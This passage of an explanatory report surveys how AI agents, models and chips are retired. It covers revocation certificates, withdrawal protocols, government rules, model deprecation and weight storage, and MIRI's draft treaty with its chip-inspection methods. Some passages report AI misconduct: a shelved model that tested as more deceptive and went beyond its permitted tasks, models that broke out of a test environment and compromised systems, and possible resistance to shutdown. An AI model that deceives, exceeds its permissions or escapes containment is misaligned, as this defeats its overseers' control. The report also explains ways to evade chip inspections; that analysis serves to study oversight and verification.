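Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the verifier never certifies that authority has ended while that authority can still cause a new action at a service the certificate covers. They also prove that the verifier cannot always reach a correct yes-or-no answer if a service offers neither a full list of its work nor a fence, because two such services could look identical from outside while only one still had a payment waiting.

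The assumptions are demanding. The company must have a complete list of the services and routes the agent's work could reach, and each service must enforce its fence and report accurately. Records must survive crashes and be impossible for attackers to forge. For the process to finish, every service must also eventually respond.

Making the list complete is probably the hardest requirement, because it is difficult to show that nothing is missing. Inspectors in South Africa had much the same problem, since they could weigh the uranium they were shown more easily than they could rule out a hidden stock. If someone had connected the invoice agent to a second bank without recording it, the certificate would not cover that bank.

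Zhu and Wang tested their software in 17 cases on a local system, using no live outside services and with harmless records standing in for actions. In the most useful comparison, they scheduled an action in a separate process and then tried to stop it. The action still went through in both cases where they only cancelled it, even though the process had acknowledged the cancellation. It also went through in the one case where they retired the grant without a fence. When they added a fence, the system rejected the same action in both cases.

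The fence also held after a restart, and against a process that had started before the shutdown and was using outdated information. All 17 cases ended as the researchers expected. A separate program they wrote to check the results confirmed every one and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately altered.

These tests are good evidence that the software follows the design. They do not measure how often deployed agents leave work behind, or whether banks and cloud companies would be willing to install fences. Zhu and Wang note that two common agent protocols, MCP and A2A, treat cancellation as a request to stop, so a company that receives an acknowledgement still has to check whether the work has stopped.

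For the invoice agent, a certificate would mean only that the agent's old authority could no longer cause a new payment at the banks on the list. Some of the agent's processes might still be running, and its task might be unfinished. The certificate would not reverse earlier payments.

### Effects that remain in the organisation

Staff may continue to use an agent's categories and routines after it has stopped. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds of effect that can remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system: lost trust, unclear responsibility, weakened staff skills, contaminated data, routines built around the system, and unrepaired harm to particular people. The paper proposes a way to deal with these effects but does not measure how common they are.

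Suppose the invoice agent labelled 200 suppliers as risky. If the company deletes the agent but leaves the labels in its database, the new accounting system may delay payments to the same suppliers, and nobody will be able to explain why. The clerks who take over may not have checked a foreign invoice for three years. Frimpong suggests asking whether records still contain the old system's classifications and whether staff can still do the original task competently.

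His withdrawal protocol has 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12. The organisation first signs a decision to withdraw the system and archives its outputs and decision logs. It then reviews what the system was for and what went wrong, and looks for lasting effects on data, routines, skills, trust and fairness. Finally, it sets up a way for people to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, makes repairs, informs the public and records the lessons.

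Each step produces documents that an auditor can inspect. For example, the organisation looks for leftover routines by comparing its written procedures from before and after the withdrawal. The protocol names the responsible officer only at step 9, which seems late because someone has to be responsible for the earlier steps too. The invoice agent's owner could take that role from the start.

Frimpong illustrates the problem with two cases, one of which is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped it, but no independent account shows whether it changed how Amazon's recruiters judged people afterwards. Frimpong accepts that any lasting influence is an inference.

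The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims. According to Frimpong, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often demanded tens of thousands of euros back. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and reports that year found that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system, but weaker evidence about the algorithm's own effects, because strict benefit rules and officials' decisions also caused much of the damage.

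Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt his protocol voluntarily, since they would have to produce evidence that others could use against them. A company that documents its failures also takes a risk that its competitors can avoid. He therefore thinks regulators or large customers would have to require the protocol, with some legal protection for honest disclosure, as aviation has for incident reports. He expects that without this protection, the protocol would attract mainly organisations with little to hide.

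### Official rules

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), written for public bodies, includes a stage for retiring AI systems. The agency's *Decommission* explains that this stage covers the whole working system, not just one model or dataset.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires public bodies to decide which components of an AI system to shut down or reuse, assess how the closure will affect their services, and tell staff, partners and users when and why the system will close. *Statement 41* requires these bodies to keep compliance records, disable the system's dedicated computing resources, wipe or repurpose its equipment, end its cloud services and make sure no data remains there.

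In an addendum for AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency also says that public bodies should securely shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. They need to do this in the right order, because some of those logs may be compliance records they should keep under Statement 41. Neither Statement 41 nor its addendum mentions revoking credentials at outside services, so a public body could wipe its own servers and still leave a token working elsewhere.

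Under the standard, public bodies "must" do these things, but IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that the government has only "encouraged" them to apply it. The standard gives instructions but no evidence of how well they work in practice.

In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, adopt procedures for decommissioning them safely, and make someone responsible for deactivating a system whose results do not fit its intended use. The framework is voluntary, though Frimpong describes it as close to mandatory in regulated industries. It sets goals without prescribing steps, so two companies could both follow it and retire their agents very differently. Frimpong complains that governance frameworks generally leave withdrawal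 poorly defined.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 mainly sets rules for developing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons, but a few of its rules concern stopping a weapon in use. The January 2023 version requires controls that give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the department's principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

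An operator who deactivates a weapon under these rules can usually activate it again, so the weapon has not been retired. To retire it, the military would also have to withdraw the authority to use it, remove its access to command networks and dispose of the weapon or its control system. An enemy can also block an order to deactivate by jamming the weapon's radio link. The limits on time and area therefore have to be built into the weapon so that they work without a signal, much as a dying battery disables a mine.

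## Retiring AI models and computing hardware

The AI model behind a retired invoice agent may still serve thousands of other customers, and only the model's developer can withdraw it from all of them. The developer can remove the model from products such as chatbots and close the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Once it has done both, nobody outside the company can use the model, but the company still has the weights, which it can store or delete.

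| What the developer does | Who can still run the model | What it takes to bring the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it from a product | Developers using the API, and the company's own staff | A change of settings |
| Also closes the API | The company's own staff | A decision to reopen the API, and enough servers |
| Stores the weights and shuts down the servers | Nobody, until someone loads the weights again | Servers, engineering work and access to the storage |
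| Deletes every copy | Nobody | New training, which would produce a different model |

AI companies often say they have retired a model when they have only removed it from a product.

### Removing a model from a product

OpenAI has removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but users objected so strongly that it restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them had asked for more time to move their creative work and other tasks to another model. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, along with several other models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

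OpenAI gave low use as its reason for retiring GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure may understate demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o and may be included in the total.

Some users had grown attached to the model, which had a flattering, agreeable style. One person quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) called it "the substrate under thousands of relationships". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others were trying to build replacements. These accounts come from people upset enough to speak up, so they are weak evidence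 of how common such attachment was. But a developer would miss these people if it asked only its business customers whether they depend on a model.

OpenAI withdrew three versions of GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March but again left them in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It later set 14 October as the retirement date for GPT-5.5. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains that people who use a subscription to sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would lose the model, while developers using the API would keep it.

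### Shelved releases and paused training

A developer can also withhold a model before anyone outside the company has used it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Shelving the model did not retire it, because OpenAI could still train the same weights further and release the result later.

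OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were also suspensions. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised some systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and said it was ready to slow development again if it could not guarantee enough control.

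OpenAI kept its weights, chips and engineers throughout the pause. The stated purpose was to fix the security problems, and two weeks may have been long enough for that. An outsider would have needed access to OpenAI's servers or records of what its chips were doing to confirm independently that the training had stopped.

### Storing or deleting the weights

In *Deprecation commitments*, published in November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to offer old models again. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps a report. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude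 Opus 3*.

Storing a model costs far less than keeping it in service. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Serving it to the public keeps chips in use day and night. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

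Commenters on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, disagreed about whether a company could cheaply restart old models from time to time. One expected a monthly run to need negligible compute, while another thought it would incur most of the cost of running the model continuously. The cost depends partly on how much work it takes to keep old software running on new machines.

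Preserved weights let researchers repeat old experiments and let investigators test a model after someone complains about it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also mentions risks to safety and model welfare. On safety, a credible promise to keep their weights might make models less likely to resist shutdown, though nobody has shown that it does. Whether a model can be harmed is also unresolved, but if it can, deleting its weights would be a harder mistake to correct than keeping them.

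The main argument for deletion is that someone can steal or restart a stored model. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights lasts only as long as the company does, and it is unclear who would get them if the company failed and its creditors sold its assets. But a thief would usually prefer a newer and more capable model, so storing an old chatbot adds little danger. Deletion makes the most sense when a model has an unusually dangerous skill and its developer has finished studying it. For a model like GPT-4o, storage seems the better default.

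A developer could also make stored weights harder to restore without destroying them. It could encrypt them and divide the key among five custodians, so that at least three would have to agree to restore the model. If the custodians later decided to delete it, three of them could destroy their shares and nobody could read the file again.

This works only if no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Even an auditor who watches a company wipe every drive on its list cannot rule out that an engineer once copied the weights to an unlisted drive.

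### Weights that are already public

A developer can no longer retire a model once it has published the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Taking down the download page would stop new downloads from that page, but existing copies would still work. A copy on a private computer does not have to contact the developer, so unlike an agent, it has no credential to revoke. A stricter licence would restrain only people who obey it. Users also modify the weights and share the results, so a search for identical files would miss many copies.

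The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that accepts that nobody can stop people using models whose weights are public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, estimates that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total is a rough measure of a model's scale. The treaty would instead ban anyone from training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations.

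That ban would be hard to enforce. Under the draft, any group of chips no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would go unmonitored. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so a small team could pass the 10²³ limit after 73 days without owning enough hardware to have to declare it. Removing a model's built-in refusals usually takes far less training than that.

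### Four ways to retire chips

Nobody can recall model weights once they are public, so a government that wants to stop large-scale AI work has to act on the hardware. It could have the chips switched off, put to other uses, moved to supervised sites or destroyed.

| Method | How quickly the owner could reverse it | Cost | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Minutes or hours | Lost work, while the chips age unused | Fairly easily, from power and heat, but they have to keep watching |
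| Repurpose | Hours to weeks, depending on the changes | Lower, because the chips still do useful work | With difficulty, because they need to know what the chips are computing |
| Move under supervision | Quickly, if the host government expels the inspectors | Transport, buildings and permanent monitoring | They know where the chips are, but still have to check how owners use them |
| Destroy | Only by making or buying new chips | The full value of the chips | Easily, if they match each chip to a register first |

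Repurposing is easier to check if it involves a physical change. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a large model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between the chips, so that a data centre could still run finished models for users but large-scale training would be impractical. To resume training, the owner would have to replace the cables, which inspectors could see. A new training method that needed less communication between chips would weaken this check.

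Destruction is the hardest method to reverse. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000, so destroying 100,000 of them would have cost about $3.1 billion in hardware alone. Destruction would also achieve little if factories kept replacing the chips. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They still prefer supervision, provided inspectors can reliably tell what the chips are doing, because the chips can run existing models for useful purposes.

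### The draft agreement

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both countries' inspectors. Within 120 days, every member would have to bring each group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site.

The draft would retire large-scale training but leave most of the hardware in use, and owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

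Each country would submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. Otherwise, a country could report 5,000 chips as scrap and repair them in secret.

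The timetable looks too optimistic. According to an appendix to the draft, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but would not register clusters of 16 until the second year. A country acting in good faith could therefore miss the 120-day deadline. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so the delay would affect a much larger share of sites than of chips.

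### Checking the declared chips

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip on a register. They can draw serial numbers at random, go to the rack without warning and test whether the right chip is there. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing or swapped, each check has a 1 − *f* chance of finding nothing wrong. The probability that *n* checks find at least one problem is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

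If 1 per cent of the chips are missing or swapped, 299 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance that every check finds nothing wrong is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05. The size of a large register makes almost no difference, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

However, 1 per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, and on MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Inspectors would therefore need to detect much smaller losses. To have the same 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 0.1 per cent, or 100 chips, they would need 2,995 checks. With 299 checks, their chance would be 26 per cent. Repeating the 299 checks every quarter with a new random sample would raise it to 70 per cent over a year, but 100 H100s could finish the banned run in 117 days.

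If inspectors check 299 chips and find no problems, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the chips on the register are missing or swapped, but they cannot confirm that every chip is there.

The formula holds only if the sample is random and inspectors recognise every substitute. An operator could copy a serial number onto a cheaper chip, so inspectors would have to test the chip's performance as well as read its label. If their test caught only 80 per cent of substitutes, they would need 373 checks instead of 299 to detect a 1 per cent swap. They would also have to stop the operator from moving chips between buildings during the inspection, perhaps by sealing the racks or visiting several sites at once.

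### Finding undeclared chips

Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so they cannot pick a chip that is not on it. If a country declares 100,000 chips and hides another 20,000, inspectors could examine all 100,000, find every one in place and learn nothing about the hidden ones. The inspectors of South Africa's uranium faced the same problem.

Sales records can help reveal hidden chips. If manufacturers delivered 130,000 chips to the country, and it has declared 100,000 and holds destruction certificates for 12,000, it has to explain the other 18,000. This method misses chips that smugglers brought in under another buyer's name. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range so wide that any total would be very uncertain.

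Power use can reveal the largest sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines and substations are visible in satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 needs only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could hide. To find clusters of that size, investigators would have to rely more on purchase records, informers and interviews with people such as cooling engineers.

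### Checking what the chips do

The number of chips someone owns does not show whether they are training a new model or running an old one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes building chips that report the amount of computation they perform both to the organisation responsible for them and directly to an international agency. Owners might then be able to keep their chips wherever they liked.

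Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, because owners could refuse to install the reporting software or tamper with it. They cite *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), which estimates that hardware able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Until better hardware exists, the MIRI draft relies on on-site inspectors.

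Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggested combining several largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. A government would then have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. They found that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

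Inspectors could also ask an operator to declare what its chips had computed, then rerun a sample of the work to check the declaration. Rerunning the work might expose sensitive data, and a military data centre would be especially reluctant to allow it. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspections at such sites, which makes it easier to accept but gives a government an obvious place to hide a banned project.

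### Objections to the draft

Better algorithms would gradually make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²². The 16 unmonitored H100s could then train it in 27 days instead of two years.

The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. It would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. This is much more intrusive than counting hardware, and a researcher can make progress at home without buying anything an inspector could trace. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think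 uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power more.

They also designed the draft for a time when running existing models seemed fairly safe. They wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement needs rechecking because developers have since released more capable models. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. If existing models can do dangerous work, inspectors have to monitor what people use them for as well as what people train, and monitoring use is harder, according to the draft.

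Many governments would reject the premise. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifices, which include useful AI systems and America's technological lead. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably refuse. According to the draft itself, neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to it.

Even governments that accepted the premise would face a commitment problem. A country that gathers its chips at declared sites makes them easier for its rivals to disable. The draft treats this as an advantage because it would discourage cheating, but a government that expects its rival to cheat first may be about as reluctant to gather its chips as the mining militia's captains are to give up their rifles. Such a government could start by declaring its largest data centres, which foreign satellites can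 already see, and wait for the other side to do the same before declaring the smaller ones.
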